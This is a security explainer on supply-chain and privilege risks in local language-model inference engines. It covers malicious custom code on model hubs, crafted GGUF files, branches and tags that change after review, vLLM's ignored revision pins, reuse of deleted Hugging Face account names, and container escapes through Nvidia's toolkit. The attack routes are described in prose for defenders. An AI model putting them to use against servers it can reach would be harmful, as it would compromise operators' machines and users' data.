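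Siddiq, of the University of Notre Dame, and colleagues measured how much of this code exists and what automatic scanners find in it. They started with a list of 15 model hubs and kept the five where standard libraries could load the models and the loading mechanism allowed custom code: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

They then selected repositories that had the tag `custom_code`, a file such as `hubconf.py`, `tokenizer.py` or `__init__.py`, or a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. They also included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. They report about 45,000 repositories in total, although their numbers for the five hubs add up to 46,097. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories (1.74 per cent) qualified.

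The study's selection rule may include models that don't need custom code, because an `__init__.py` file is common in Python projects. The study also probably counts some models twice in its total, because OpenCSG introduced a feature for copying repositories from other hubs in bulk.

Many Python files in a repository, such as training scripts or leftovers from an earlier version, have nothing to do with loading the model. To exclude these, the researchers did a reachability analysis with a tool called JARVIS. It starts from the files that a loading library would import first and traces the functions they call, directly or indirectly. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 (about 52 per cent) were reachable. The true number may be higher, because the analysis can't always follow imports that a program chooses while running.

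The researchers ran four scanners. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for risky programming patterns, and YARA compares files with signatures, many of them from known malware. The table gives the share of selected repositories in which each scanner found something.

| Hub | Repositories | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
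| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.0% | 12.5% | none | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | none | 11.5% |

The high percentages for OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub come from a handful of repositories. The ranking of the larger hubs depends on the tool. OpenCSG ranks worst by far with Bandit but best with CodeQL.

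On Hugging Face, 78 per cent of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, and over 98 per cent of CodeQL's were possible timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a comparison takes. Timing attacks are an unlikely concern in a language model's code, which usually has no secret to compare. Semgrep's findings are more relevant here, since about two thirds of the weaknesses it identified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of data, mostly with pickle.

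YARA's matches on Hugging Face may not be a reliable guide to actual malware, because 83 per cent of them were for a signature that identifies a 3D visualisation format. Model repositories are unlikely to contain almost 25,000 such files, so many of these matches are probably coincidences. The next most common signatures were for code that detects virtual machines, which malware uses to hide from analysts but legitimate programs also have reasons to use. The study describes these matches as malicious code in its conclusion, but its results section more carefully calls them indicators and says they aren't clear evidence of malware.

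A scanner can correctly identify a pattern in code without revealing the author's intentions. Bandit's precision was about 91 per cent in earlier research, so most of its warnings correctly identify the pattern they name. The `assert` statements it flags are nearly always harmless, but the same rule would have flagged the `assert` behind CVE-2026-41523 in vLLM itself. A person has to review the warnings because the rule can't distinguish a routine test from an `assert` that is the only protection against an attack.

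The opposite error, missing malicious code, is more dangerous. Code that reads an access token and sends it to a website can be short and tidy, and may match none of the patterns. Attackers have also delayed their code, or made it check its surroundings first, to get past scanners. Siddiq and colleagues tried several tools that check model files for hidden code, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and found nothing in the reachable files. This is unsurprising because the tools mainly inspect pickle and similar formats, not a repository's Python code.

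When the study checked the five hubs in October 2025, only Hugging Face had a comprehensive scanning system, which scans every upload. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions by hand. None of the hubs had a full sandbox for custom code.

### Flaws in local inference engines

*LIMA*, by Sen, Longoria and Liu, examines the engines rather than the repository code covered by the study of five hubs, and deals mainly with the malformed-data route. It collects 60 publicly disclosed flaws in four programs: 25 in vLLM, 15 each in llama.cpp and Ollama, and 5 in LocalAI. An attacker could trigger 25 of the 60 (42 per cent) through model files or the process of fetching and importing them. Eleven of these were memory errors in llama.cpp, and seven let a crafted file crash Ollama. Another four were in how Ollama exchanges models with a registry, and allowed attacks such as deleting files or stealing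 tokens.

Only two of the 25 were in vLLM, and both came from loading pickle files. The failures of `trust_remote_code` aren't in this group, so the study understates how often vLLM's loading process has gone wrong. The study was also limited to published flaws, and the number published depends on how closely people have looked at each program.

They then built a scanner, LIMAScan, which creates new test files and requests based on patterns in the 60 flaws. It starts each engine in a container, feeds it a test, and checks whether the engine has crashed, logged a serious error or leaked information. A full run of 33 tests took about four minutes.

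LIMAScan triggered 13 known flaws, which the researchers describe as still unpatched in the latest stable releases. This is misleading for the nine flaws in vLLM. The researchers tested vLLM 0.8.3, although version 0.14.0 was already available in January 2026 and the other engines they tested date from about February 2026. The nine results show only that the older version had these flaws, which may still matter to operators who haven't updated for a year. The other four flaws were in more recent software, one in Ollama 0.17.0 and three in LocalAI 3.12.1.

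The scanner also found seven new flaws, four of which the study attributes to model files. In the two found in Ollama, the server read a length from the GGUF header as an unsigned integer, then converted it to a signed one. A very large length became negative, passed the maximum-length check, and crashed the server when Ollama tried to use it.

Updating one engine doesn't fix a similar mistake in another. One of the LocalAI flaws started from an older llama.cpp bug involving a file that declared an enormous number of metadata entries. llama.cpp's developers had fixed the bug, and LIMAScan confirmed that the current version handled such a file safely. LocalAI used a different parser, written by other people in another language, and tried to reserve memory for more than four billion entries until the operating system killed it.

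Five of the seven flaws cause only a crash. The other two, both in LocalAI, are more serious. One allowed a template in a model configuration to reveal the server's environment variables. The other allowed a configuration to list tool servers for LocalAI to start, and LocalAI ran any command in the list without checking it. Sen and colleagues reported all seven flaws to the developers, who had not fixed them when the study appeared.

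Most fixes for earlier memory errors were short, often a single check on a number from the header. The researchers take this as a sign that developers had not treated model files as hostile input the way they treat network traffic.

### What a reputable publisher protects against

A common reply to these risks is that sensible people download models from well-known companies, which have no reason to attack their users. Red Hat similarly advises users to address CVE-2026-4944 by loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories on Hugging Face.

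The reply is right about much of the risk. Somebody who loads only a few models from established publishers avoids the simplest attack, in which a stranger copies a popular model, adds malicious code and offers the result as an improved version. Confirmed cases also seem rare. According to Siddiq and colleagues, an earlier detection tool called MalHug identified 91 malicious models. Hugging Face hosts 2.1 million models, although nobody knows how many malicious ones MalHug missed.

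However, people often load a copy of a model made by someone other than its developer. A company may release a model as safetensors, and within days volunteers publish smaller, quantized versions for home computers, many of them in GGUF. Siddiq and colleagues link peaks in new Hugging Face repositories to major releases such as Llama 4 and Qwen-3, which prompted thousands of these derivatives. The derivatives keep the original model's name in their titles, so the name doesn't show who made the file. Hugging Face's verified badges help identify the organisation behind an account, but they don't mean that anyone has audited its code.

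The publisher's reputation is also irrelevant when someone else supplies or alters the file. A client of an exposed Ollama server can upload a model file, and LocalAI lets clients import a configuration. Another user or process on the host may have altered a file in the shared model cache. CVE-2025-66448 allowed code to run from a repository that the operator had never selected.

An attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account also gains its reputation and download counts, which make users more likely to turn on `trust_remote_code`. A repository that was harmless when they reviewed it may contain different code the next time the server starts.

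## Branches that change after review, and what pinning fixes

Suppose a team wants to serve a model whose repository contains its own Python code. On Monday an engineer reads the files on the repository's `main` branch, finds nothing wrong and approves the model. On Tuesday somebody steals the publisher's password and adds a commit to `main`. On Wednesday the server restarts with the same command as on Monday, looks up `main` and runs the new code.

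`main` is a mutable reference, a name that its owner can later point to different content. The engineer approved a set of files, but the server loads whatever `main` points to when the server starts, so after Monday, whoever controls the publisher's account decides what the server runs.

A cache left over from Monday may delay the change. A program that works offline reads Monday's commit from `refs/main` and uses it, while one that first checks on the Hub where `main` points gets Tuesday's. A new machine has no cache, so two servers started with the same command can end up with different files.

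An attacker can sometimes change a branch without a password. The security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker could hijack a model conversion service on Hugging Face and send change requests to any repository in the name of Hugging Face's conversion bot. A maintainer who trusted the bot and accepted the request would have put the attacker's files on the branch.

The gap between check and use can also be much shorter than two days. When loading a model, Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, used to check the configuration from one request for custom code, then load the files from a second request. A publisher who changed the branch between the two requests could run unchecked code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the security firm Zafran measured the gap at around 0.3 seconds, and the attack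 worked only on a first download. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.5 and lists 0.38.0 as the fixed version. Users who requested a specific commit were safe even before the fix, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446*, because both requests returned the same content.

### Branches, tags and hashes

Pinning means telling the engine to load one fixed commit. In the example command from the first section, it takes one more option:

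```
    --model Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B \
    --revision <full commit hash>
```

A careful operator also sets the separate revisions for the tokenizer and the repository's Python code. Setting any of these revisions to a branch or tag looks like pinning but gives much less protection.

| Reference | What it identifies | Who can make it refer to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | the latest commit in a line of work | anyone who can write to the repository |
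| Tag | a commit, usually a release | anyone who can delete or move tags in the repository |
| Commit hash | one state of all the files in a repository, and its history | nobody, since different content has a different hash |
| File hash | the content of one file, wherever it came from | nobody, for the same reason |

Developers commonly treat tags as fixed because they mark releases. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, tested this assumption by comparing successive snapshots of public code repositories from 2016 to 2025. They found 10.2 million changes to tags in 188,713 repositories, or 0.41 per cent of those they could check. Most of the changes were deletions, which users notice because the download fails. In 626,008 cases, however, the tag kept its name but its target changed, and in 68 per cent of these the files were different. The true numbers are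 probably higher because the archive they used visits each repository only occasionally.

GitHub repositories with more than 500 stars were about 30 times as likely to have changed a tag as those with one star or none. The study covers software on platforms such as GitHub and GitLab and gives no separate figure for model hubs, so it can't be used to estimate how often model publishers move their tags.

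One case in the data was an attack. On 14 March 2025, 346 tags in a copy of tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used tool for automated builds, moved to the same malicious commit. Its code copied the memory of build machines, including access tokens, into log files. Projects got the attacker's code whether they had asked for version 39 or version 47. Of the 346 tags, 340 had stayed the same for at least 148 days, so users could not have predicted the change from the tags' past stability.

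In August 2025, GitHub introduced releases whose tags nobody can move. Maintainers have to turn the feature on, and it doesn't apply to other platforms.

A file hash gives the strictest check because it works wherever the file came from. Nixpkgs, a large collection of Linux packages, records a hash of the source code alongside the tag. Rapaport and colleagues found 32 packages that referred to a changed tag. Seven failed to build with the stored copies turned off, three because the downloaded code no longer matched its recorded hash. A failed build is inconvenient, but it happens before anybody runs the altered code.

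A commit hash in a download request gives a slightly weaker guarantee in practice, because it only specifies which version the Hub should send. Unless the program recomputes the hashes afterwards, it relies on the Hub, and later on its own disk, to supply the right files.

### How vLLM's pins came loose

A pin protects an operator only if the engine applies it to everything it loads. vLLM did not do this before version 0.22.0, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-47155. According to Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code*, a reprint of the project's advisory, operators expected that if they pinned a model or its code, every file vLLM loaded as part of that model would come from the pinned version, unless vLLM offered and enforced a separate pin for that file.

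Five kinds of file broke the rule:

- **Python code from a repository.** vLLM has a separate pin for code, `--code-revision`, but ignored it when importing classes through `auto_map`. It could then load the default version of the code.
- **GGUF files requested directly.** If the operator gave the repository and the file name together, vLLM downloaded the file without passing on the revision.
- **Kimi-K2.5's image processor**, which prepares pictures for the model.
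- **Side weights for BGE-M3**, a model that search systems use to compare texts. The main weights followed the pin, but the weights for two additional search methods did not.
- **Kimi-Audio's audio component.** The repository keeps this part, a version of the speech model Whisper, in a subfolder. vLLM loaded both its configuration and its weights without the pin.

Kimi-Audio is the clearest case because all the files are in one repository. An operator could review and pin a commit, and the main weights would come from it, but the audio component would come from whatever was on the default branch at the time. Someone who changed only the audio component's subfolder could alter how the model interpreted speech. The server's records would still show the reviewed commit, so an engineer rolling back the model or investigating a strange answer would be working from the wrong information.

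The cause is similar to that of the `trust_remote_code` failures, in that several places in the code did not pass on the operator's setting. The general loader used the pinned revision for the main weights but fetched any additional weights as the model's own code in vLLM specified, and the code for BGE-M3 and Kimi-Audio specified no revision.

The report does not claim that anyone tampered with a real model this way, that the flaw gets around `trust_remote_code`, or that it lets strangers run code on the server. An attacker would still need to change the repository, and most of the five paths load data rather than Python. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity, at 6.5, with a high impact on integrity. Pinning Qwen3-0.6B, the model in the example command, would probably have worked, because a plain text model in safetensors format needs none of these paths.

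According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), all vLLM versions before 0.22.0 are affected and the remedy is to upgrade. An operator could easily have missed the reason to upgrade, because the release notes for 0.22.0 don't mention this fix, even though they summarise 459 commits and include fixes for individual chips.

### How rarely projects pin their models

CVE-2026-47155 affected operators who had pinned, but most projects seem not to pin. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel selected the 1,668 of GitHub's top 50,000 open-source repositories that used Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. They used an automated tool to check how their code downloaded models, tokenizers and datasets, and rated 1,618 repositories unsafe, 48 partially safe and 2 safe.

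In Hinds and Kammel's code examples, a download is unsafe if it gives no revision, a branch such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0.0`, and safe if it gives a commit hash. They don't define "partially safe", which presumably means that a repository pinned some downloads and not others. Their headline figure of 99 per cent fits only if it includes the 48 partially safe repositories, because the unsafe ones alone make up 97 per cent.

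"Unsafe" here means that somebody else could change the files, not that anyone has or that the current files are malicious. The survey counts source code rather than running servers, so some of the 15,320 files it flags may be tests or tutorials. It doesn't cover private company code or people who start vLLM from the command line. Still, a result of 2 in 1,668 strongly suggests that pinning is not normal practice in popular projects.

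In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for code that used any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as dangerous. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 repositories. They also turned 1,156 Python files into graphs of how data moves through the code and searched these for recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check on where a model came from or whether its content was intact.

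The method kept only the most common patterns for each library, so a few careful projects would not have shown up. It also removed nearly all text values except the models' names from the graphs. A commit hash is a text value, so a pinned download would probably have looked the same as an unpinned one. The study is good evidence that developers rarely verify models, but only the older survey by Hinds and Kammel measures pinning.

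Pinning is useful even when there is no attacker. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software that uses language models, includes "No Model Version Pinning" because results from a model that changes without notice can't be compared with last month's. Hosted models have the same problem, since `gpt-4o` can refer to a newer model over time, while `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` is one fixed version. The catalogue recommends recording the fixed identifier with every run.

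### What Bandit's B615 check finds

Hinds and Kammel also developed *B615*, a check for Bandit, one of the scanners used in the study of five model hubs. It searches Python code for calls to functions that download from Hugging Face, such as `from_pretrained`, `load_dataset`, `hf_hub_download` and `snapshot_download`. It reports a call if the revision is missing or is a branch or tag. It also reports `refs/pr/1`, which points to a proposed change that the owner may never have accepted. Each warning has medium severity and high confidence. Bandit has included the check since version 1.8.6.

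B615 takes little effort to run and would catch much of what the survey found. It should have caught one of the five faults in vLLM, since the GGUF loader called `hf_hub_download` with no revision. The image processor download would have been harder to catch, because vLLM used its own function, which isn't among the patterns Bandit lists.

The check reads Python files, so it can't detect a missing `--revision` in a `docker run` command or a deployment file. A team that serves models with vLLM may have no Python code of its own, in which case B615 would report nothing even if the server were loading `main`.

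### Other inputs that can change

The container image in the example command, `vllm/vllm-openai:latest`, has the same weakness as an unpinned model, because `latest` is a tag and can be moved to a different image. Whoever replaces the image can run code on the server without exploiting a flaw in how vLLM loads models. Docker normally downloads an image only if the machine has no copy under that tag, so an old server may keep running an old release while a new server, started with the same command, runs the newest. A version number is easier to track than `latest`, but it is also a tag. To pin the content, the operator has to specify the image's digest, a hash that plays the same role as a commit hash.

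Adapters can change a model's behaviour while it is running, without any change to its main files. vLLM can load and unload adapters through its API, but only if the operator has turned on two settings. The project warns that this is not a secure operation and recommends limiting it to trusted administrators. A client who can load an adapter can change the answers that other users get from it, and the pin on the main model will not show any difference. (The unprotected `/update_weights` path raises the same problem for the main weights.)

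A publisher's name can also pass to someone else. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can then create a model with the same full name as the deleted model. In the simplest case, programs that use the model fail after the deletion and start working again once an attacker uploads a replacement.

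The more dangerous case begins when a company transfers its models to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working and nobody updates it. If the company later deletes its old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and code that still uses the old name loads the attacker's model without interruption.

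Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers no longer existed. For each platform, the researchers registered one of these publishers' names and uploaded a model with hidden code, which gave them a command line on the machine that ran it. On Vertex AI, that machine was a container with limited access. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the model's endpoint, which they describe as a first foothold in the customer's environment. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

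Pinning to a commit hash protects against this attack. A new repository under an old name doesn't contain the old commit, so a request for it fails. The attacker could upload a copy of the original commit, but then its files would also be the originals.

A pin offers less protection against someone who can write to the server's disk. vLLM treats its cache directories as private and loads their contents without a cryptographic integrity check. Some of the cached formats can run code, so a user or program with write access could take over the server. The example command keeps the cache of compiled code inside the container, but moving it to a shared folder to speed up startup exposes the server to anyone who can write there. vLLM recommends that only the account running the process be able to read or change the cache.

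The example mounts the Hugging Face cache. If another program on the host alters a file in a commit's folder there, the folder still has the commit hash as its name. A server pinned to that commit would load the altered file unless something recomputed the file's hash first.

### What each remedy proves

Operators can protect themselves in several ways, and each answers a different question about the files.

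| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned commit | the server asked for one fixed version | whether that version is safe, and whether anyone has altered the local copy |
| Recorded file hashes | each file is the same as the one on record | whether the file on record is safe |
| Internal mirror | the files came from the organisation's own storage | who can write to the storage, and what they copied there |
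| Vendored code | the model's Python code came from the organisation's own codebase | the weights, configuration and other data |
| Signed model | the holder of a certain key signed exactly these files | whether the key holder is trustworthy and still has sole control of the key |

In the example at the start of this section, a pin would have been enough. On Wednesday the server would have fetched Monday's commit, whatever had happened to `main` since.

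An internal mirror is a copy of the model in storage that the organisation controls. Baseten's *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security* says a private copy gives the same protection as a pin and still works if the publisher moves or deletes the model. The copy protects like a pin only if it stays fixed. A mirror that follows `main` would have copied Tuesday's commit and served it on Wednesday from a source that everybody in the company trusts. Unit 42 recommends copying a model only after scanning and verifying it. A complete local copy would presumably also have avoided most of the faults in CVE-2026-47155, because vLLM would have had less reason to contact the Hub.

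Vendoring means copying somebody else's code into one's own codebase. If a model needs custom Python, the team can vendor those files and review every change as it does for its own software. This works well for a few hundred lines of code. Vendoring the weights is impractical because they are too large and nobody can review them by reading, so the team still has to pin them.

Unlike the other measures, a signature gives evidence of who approved the files. The publisher signs the model with a secret key, and the operator checks the signature with a matching public key. In the example, the thief had the publisher's password but could not have produced a valid signature for Tuesday's files if the signing key was kept somewhere else. A signature would have added little if the thief could also sign through the publisher's account. The operator also has to know the right public key in advance and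 reject models that fail the check. An attacker may still be able to offer an earlier signed version with a known flaw, because its signature can still be valid. Signature checks also appear far from routine among operators, since no common pattern in the study by Nguyen and colleagues included any check of a model's origin.

None of these remedies shows that a model is harmless. Pinning keeps the files as they were when reviewed, so its value depends on how good the review was. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It contained a Python file that downloaded a program for stealing data from Windows machines. The repository had more than 200,000 recorded downloads and was among the most popular on the site before Hugging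 Face removed it. Anyone who had pinned that commit would have got the same malware every time.

### What a pin costs

An unpinned model repository can become dangerous between one restart and the next, even if it contains no Python files. In CVE-2026-4372, a single field in `config.json` could run code through Hugging Face's Transformers library with `trust_remote_code` off, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Baseten, which hosts models for other companies, recommends pinning only if the operator uses `trust_remote_code`, needs consistent results for an evaluation or has security rules that demand it. The first condition is too narrow because it misses attacks like CVE-2026-4372.

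Baseten's other point, that pins create work, is fair. Somebody has to notice a new version, review the changes and update the hash. Until then, the server lacks the publisher's fixes, such as corrections to the chat template or the model's Python code.

The delay matters much more for the container image than for the model. A published model may go months without a security-related change, so an operator who stays on an old commit usually loses little, but the inference engine in the image needs frequent fixes. Someone who pinned the image at vLLM 0.21 to guard against a replaced tag would have kept every flaw that 0.22.0 fixed, including the one that made vLLM ignore pins. A sensible arrangement is to pin both, change the model only when there is a reason to, and check for a new engine release on a fixed schedule or whenever a security advisory appears.

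## What the privileges of the process add

If hostile code is already running inside vLLM, perhaps from a crafted video or a model's own Python file, it can do whatever the operating system lets the server do. Those permissions are the server's privileges. The code can read much of what an attacker might want without special privileges, because the process has to hold its users' prompts, the weights and its environment variables in memory. Higher privileges add access to things outside the process.

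| Level | Files | Devices | Processes | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user in a restricted container | those its account may open, in the image and in mounted folders | the GPUs given to the container | mostly those of the same user in the container | whatever the container can connect to |
| Root in a container | nearly all files in the container and in mounted folders | the same GPUs | all those in the container | the same, with the ability to forge some traffic |
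| Privileged container | also the host's disks | nearly all the host's devices | the host's too, after one more step | often the host's own |
| Root on the host | all | all | all, including those in other containers | all the host's networks |

### An ordinary user in a restricted container

vLLM's image for Nvidia GPUs includes an ordinary account, which operators can choose by adding `--user 2000:0` to the command. The first number is the user and the second is the group. Group 0 is root's group, but membership doesn't make anyone an administrator. It only gives access to files that root's group may open.

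An intruder with this account can't change most of the system files in the container, but can probably change the model cache. The server saves its downloads there, so vLLM tells operators who mount the folder to make it writable by group 0. If the intruder alters a stored model, other programs on the host that use the same folder will load the altered version.

An operator can prevent this by downloading the model beforehand and mounting the folder read-only. Pinning also helps, because a server that requests a fixed commit doesn't have to update the record of where `main` points.

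The account a process runs under also makes little difference to its network access. By default, a Docker container can connect to the internet, and usually to the organisation's internal servers, whichever user it runs as. An intruder can therefore send out stolen prompts and look for other machines to attack without becoming root.

### Root in a container

The Nvidia image runs as root by default "for backward compatibility". Existing deployments mount their folders under `/root`, and changing the default would break some of them. At least two releases, 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, needed root because they loaded a library from root's home directory. The image can now serve a model under the ordinary account, so root remains the default for convenience.

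Docker withholds most of root's special privileges, called capabilities, but it leaves one that lets root ignore ordinary file permissions. An intruder with root can therefore replace vLLM's code inside the container. The change survives a container restart and disappears only when the operator creates a new container from the image.

By default, Docker also uses the same user numbers inside and outside the container. Root in the container is user 0, so the host treats it as its own root user when it opens a file in a mounted folder. In the example command, this exposes only the Hugging Face cache. Some people mount their entire home directory because it is easier, which would also give the intruder their source code and login keys. Mounting the socket that programs use to control Docker is worse, because anyone who can control Docker can start a new container with access to the host's whole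 disk.

### Shared memory, tracing and system calls

Root is only part of the picture, because other flags in vLLM's commands remove barriers that would still restrict a root process.

The example uses `--ipc=host` because vLLM needs shared memory, particularly when it splits a model over several GPUs and the workers exchange large blocks of numbers. AWS gives the same reason in its eight-GPU example. Docker's default of 64 megabytes of shared memory can be too small.

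The container doesn't need the host's shared memory. vLLM's instructions list `--shm-size` as an alternative to `--ipc=host`, and this option gives the container a larger shared memory area of its own. If two model servers on the same machine both run with `--ipc=host`, they share the same area, and root in one of them may be able to read or corrupt the other's data.

The command for AMD GPUs adds two more settings, one of which, `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined`, turns off Docker's system-call filter. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for instance to open a file, and the filter normally blocks the calls that containers rarely need. Without it, hostile code can make those calls too, and a bug in any of them might let the code escape the container.

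The other setting, `--cap-add=SYS_PTRACE`, lets a process trace other processes, which includes reading and changing their memory. It adds fairly little risk here, because the container has its own list of processes and the intruder is already inside the most valuable one. The setting would be much more dangerous in a container that shared the host's process list.

vLLM's instructions don't say why AMD users need either setting. The command in Ollama's *Docker* gives the container two AMD device files and leaves Docker's filter on. Ollama and vLLM use different software to run models, so vLLM might need a call that Ollama doesn't. Still, the comparison shows that the hardware itself doesn't require an open filter, and an operator could reasonably start vLLM without the two settings and see whether anything fails.

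### Privileged containers

vLLM's command for Intel GPUs uses `--privileged`. This flag gives the container every capability, turns off the system-call filter and opens nearly all of the host's devices, including its disks. Root in such a container can attach the host's disk and edit the files on it, including the programs that the host runs when it starts. The container is still useful for packaging software, but it hardly restricts an intruder.

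The same command includes `--network=host`, which gives the container the host's network instead of its own. Programs on the host that accept only local connections, such as Ollama in its default configuration, will therefore accept connections from the container. vLLM also opens its internal ports, which Docker shields in the Nvidia example, directly on the host, where only a firewall can block outside connections to them.

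Deployments that span several machines may have good reasons to use the host's network, such as speed. A single server with one public port doesn't need it, because `-p` can publish that port.

It is harder to tell whether `--privileged` is needed. Programs use Intel GPUs through the device files in `/dev/dri`, and vLLM's command already passes that folder to the container. The flag therefore looks unnecessary, at least for a single GPU, although some driver or multi-GPU feature may depend on it.

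SGLang's *Installation* for sglang-omni, a separate project, also recommends a privileged container with the host's network and shared memory. The reason may be that the container's image includes a communication library that supports specialised network hardware. A developer who copies the command to try a model on a workstation without that hardware gets the same exposure.

### Root on the host

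Root on the host can read every file and the memory of every process, including those in other containers. It can also change the kernel, Docker and the logs. If an intruder gets this far, deleting the container doesn't remove them, and the safe response is to rebuild the machine. (If the host is a virtual machine, the intruder controls only that virtual machine and not the physical one underneath.)

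An operator can also grant this level of access by running an engine directly on the host as root. The recommended setup in Ollama's *Linux* avoids this by creating a separate account, `ollama`, for the service and disabling its login shell. The disabled shell prevents people from logging in as `ollama`, although hostile code inside the server could still start its own shell. The installer adds the account to the `render` and `video` groups, which commonly have access to the GPU's device files, so a program doesn't have to be root to use a GPU.

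An ordinary account on the host is not always safer than root in a container. The `ollama` account can see which other programs are running, read any file that is open to all users, and connect to services that listen only locally, whereas root in a well-restricted container can do none of these. But a kernel bug that turns an ordinary user into root gives an intruder the whole machine in either case.

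### Defaults in Ollama and SGLang

The engines' published commands differ more than one might expect for programs that do much the same job.

| Setup | Account | Shared memory | Extra privileges | Access to host folders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Nvidia | root | the host's | none | Hugging Face cache |
| vLLM, AMD | probably root | the host's | tracing, no system-call filter | Hugging Face cache |
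| vLLM, Intel | probably root | the host's | privileged, host's network | Hugging Face cache, and the disks through privileged mode |
| SGLang, Nvidia | probably root | the host's | none | Hugging Face cache |
| Ollama in a container | root | its own | none | none |
| Ollama as a Linux service | `ollama` | the host's | GPU groups | whatever the account may open |

"Probably root" is an inference from the commands, which mount the cache under `/root`. The evidence for Ollama's container is direct. Minimus, which sells a hardened version, says the public image runs as root. Chainguard, which also sells one, lists its image's non-root account as a difference from the official image.

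Ollama's container has less access to the host than vLLM's. It stores models in a volume, a storage area that Docker manages, so an intruder who alters them affects only containers that use that volume. The command that starts the container also leaves its shared memory separate from the host's.

SGLang's command is close to vLLM's. It sets `--shm-size` to 32 gigabytes, but this has no effect because it also sets `--ipc=host`, which makes the container use the host's shared memory. For production, SGLang recommends an image that is about 40 per cent smaller because it leaves out build tools. An intruder would have fewer programs to use, but the process has the same privileges.

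Nvidia offers another SGLang container as part of Dynamo, its software for serving models across many GPUs. It runs as an ordinary user, but the command that starts it adds the tracing capability and access to the host's shared memory. The capability probably matters less than it would for root, because Linux doesn't normally activate it for an ordinary user's process. The container can still access the shared memory, a weakness that an operator would miss by checking only the user account.

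### Why a GPU makes isolation harder

Sharing the host's kernel is a particular problem for containers that use a GPU, because an important part of the GPU driver runs in that kernel. Libraries in the container prepare work for the GPU and pass it to the driver on the host through a device file.

Hostile code in the container can send its own requests to that driver. If the driver mishandles one, the error occurs in the host's kernel, where the container's restrictions don't apply. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* describes a flaw of this general kind in Nvidia's Linux driver, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An operator can reduce the exposure by updating the driver, but can't block access to the device file, because the model server needs it.

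The example command also uses `--gpus all`, although it starts only one worker. Giving the container a single GPU would stop an intruder from taking over the computing power of the other GPUs, but it wouldn't protect the driver.

On machines with Nvidia GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects each new container to the driver by adding the right device files and driver libraries. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and handles input from the container's image, a combination that has led to several serious flaws.

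### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that let a malicious image take over the host. When Docker creates a container, the toolkit runs small helper programs called hooks. One of them lets containers use newer versions of CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, with older drivers. This hook ran on the host with high privileges but inherited environment variables from the image, and an attacker could set one that made the hook load an extra library when it started. Because the hook's working directory held the container's files, it could load a library that the attacker had put in the image, which gave the attacker's code root on the host.

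The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 and affects all versions up to 1.17.7, although in versions before 1.17.5 only one of the toolkit's modes is vulnerable. Wiz reported it in May 2025 at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and Nvidia published its advisory in July. Version 1.17.8 fixes it. Operators who couldn't update could turn off the hook. vLLM users might lose little by doing so, because the vLLM image has its own setting for using newer CUDA versions with older drivers.

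The GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters of machines, also received the fix, but sources differ on which version first included it. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected, while GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists only versions up to 25.3.0. Administrators can confirm whether a cluster has the fix by checking the version of the toolkit itself.

The attack required a malicious image, so it wouldn't have helped someone whose code was already running inside vLLM unless they could also start new containers. The main danger was to cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared machines. The example command uses the `latest` tag, so the attack would have succeeded against its operator if someone had replaced the image behind that tag with a malicious one. Pinning the image's digest would have helped, but adding `--user 2000:0` would not, because that setting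 applies only to the server and the hook ran before the server started.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0132, also allowed a full takeover of the host. Wiz says it used flaws of this kind to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that run other people's models or software. Nvidia released a patch for CVE-2024-0132 in September 2024. SecurityWeek's *Trend Micro Flags Incomplete Nvidia Patch That Leaves AI Containers Exposed* reports that the patch did not fully solve the problem, and The Hacker News (2025) lists a bypass, CVE-2025-23359, with a severity score of 8.3. An operator who installed the first patch promptly could therefore still have been vulnerable.

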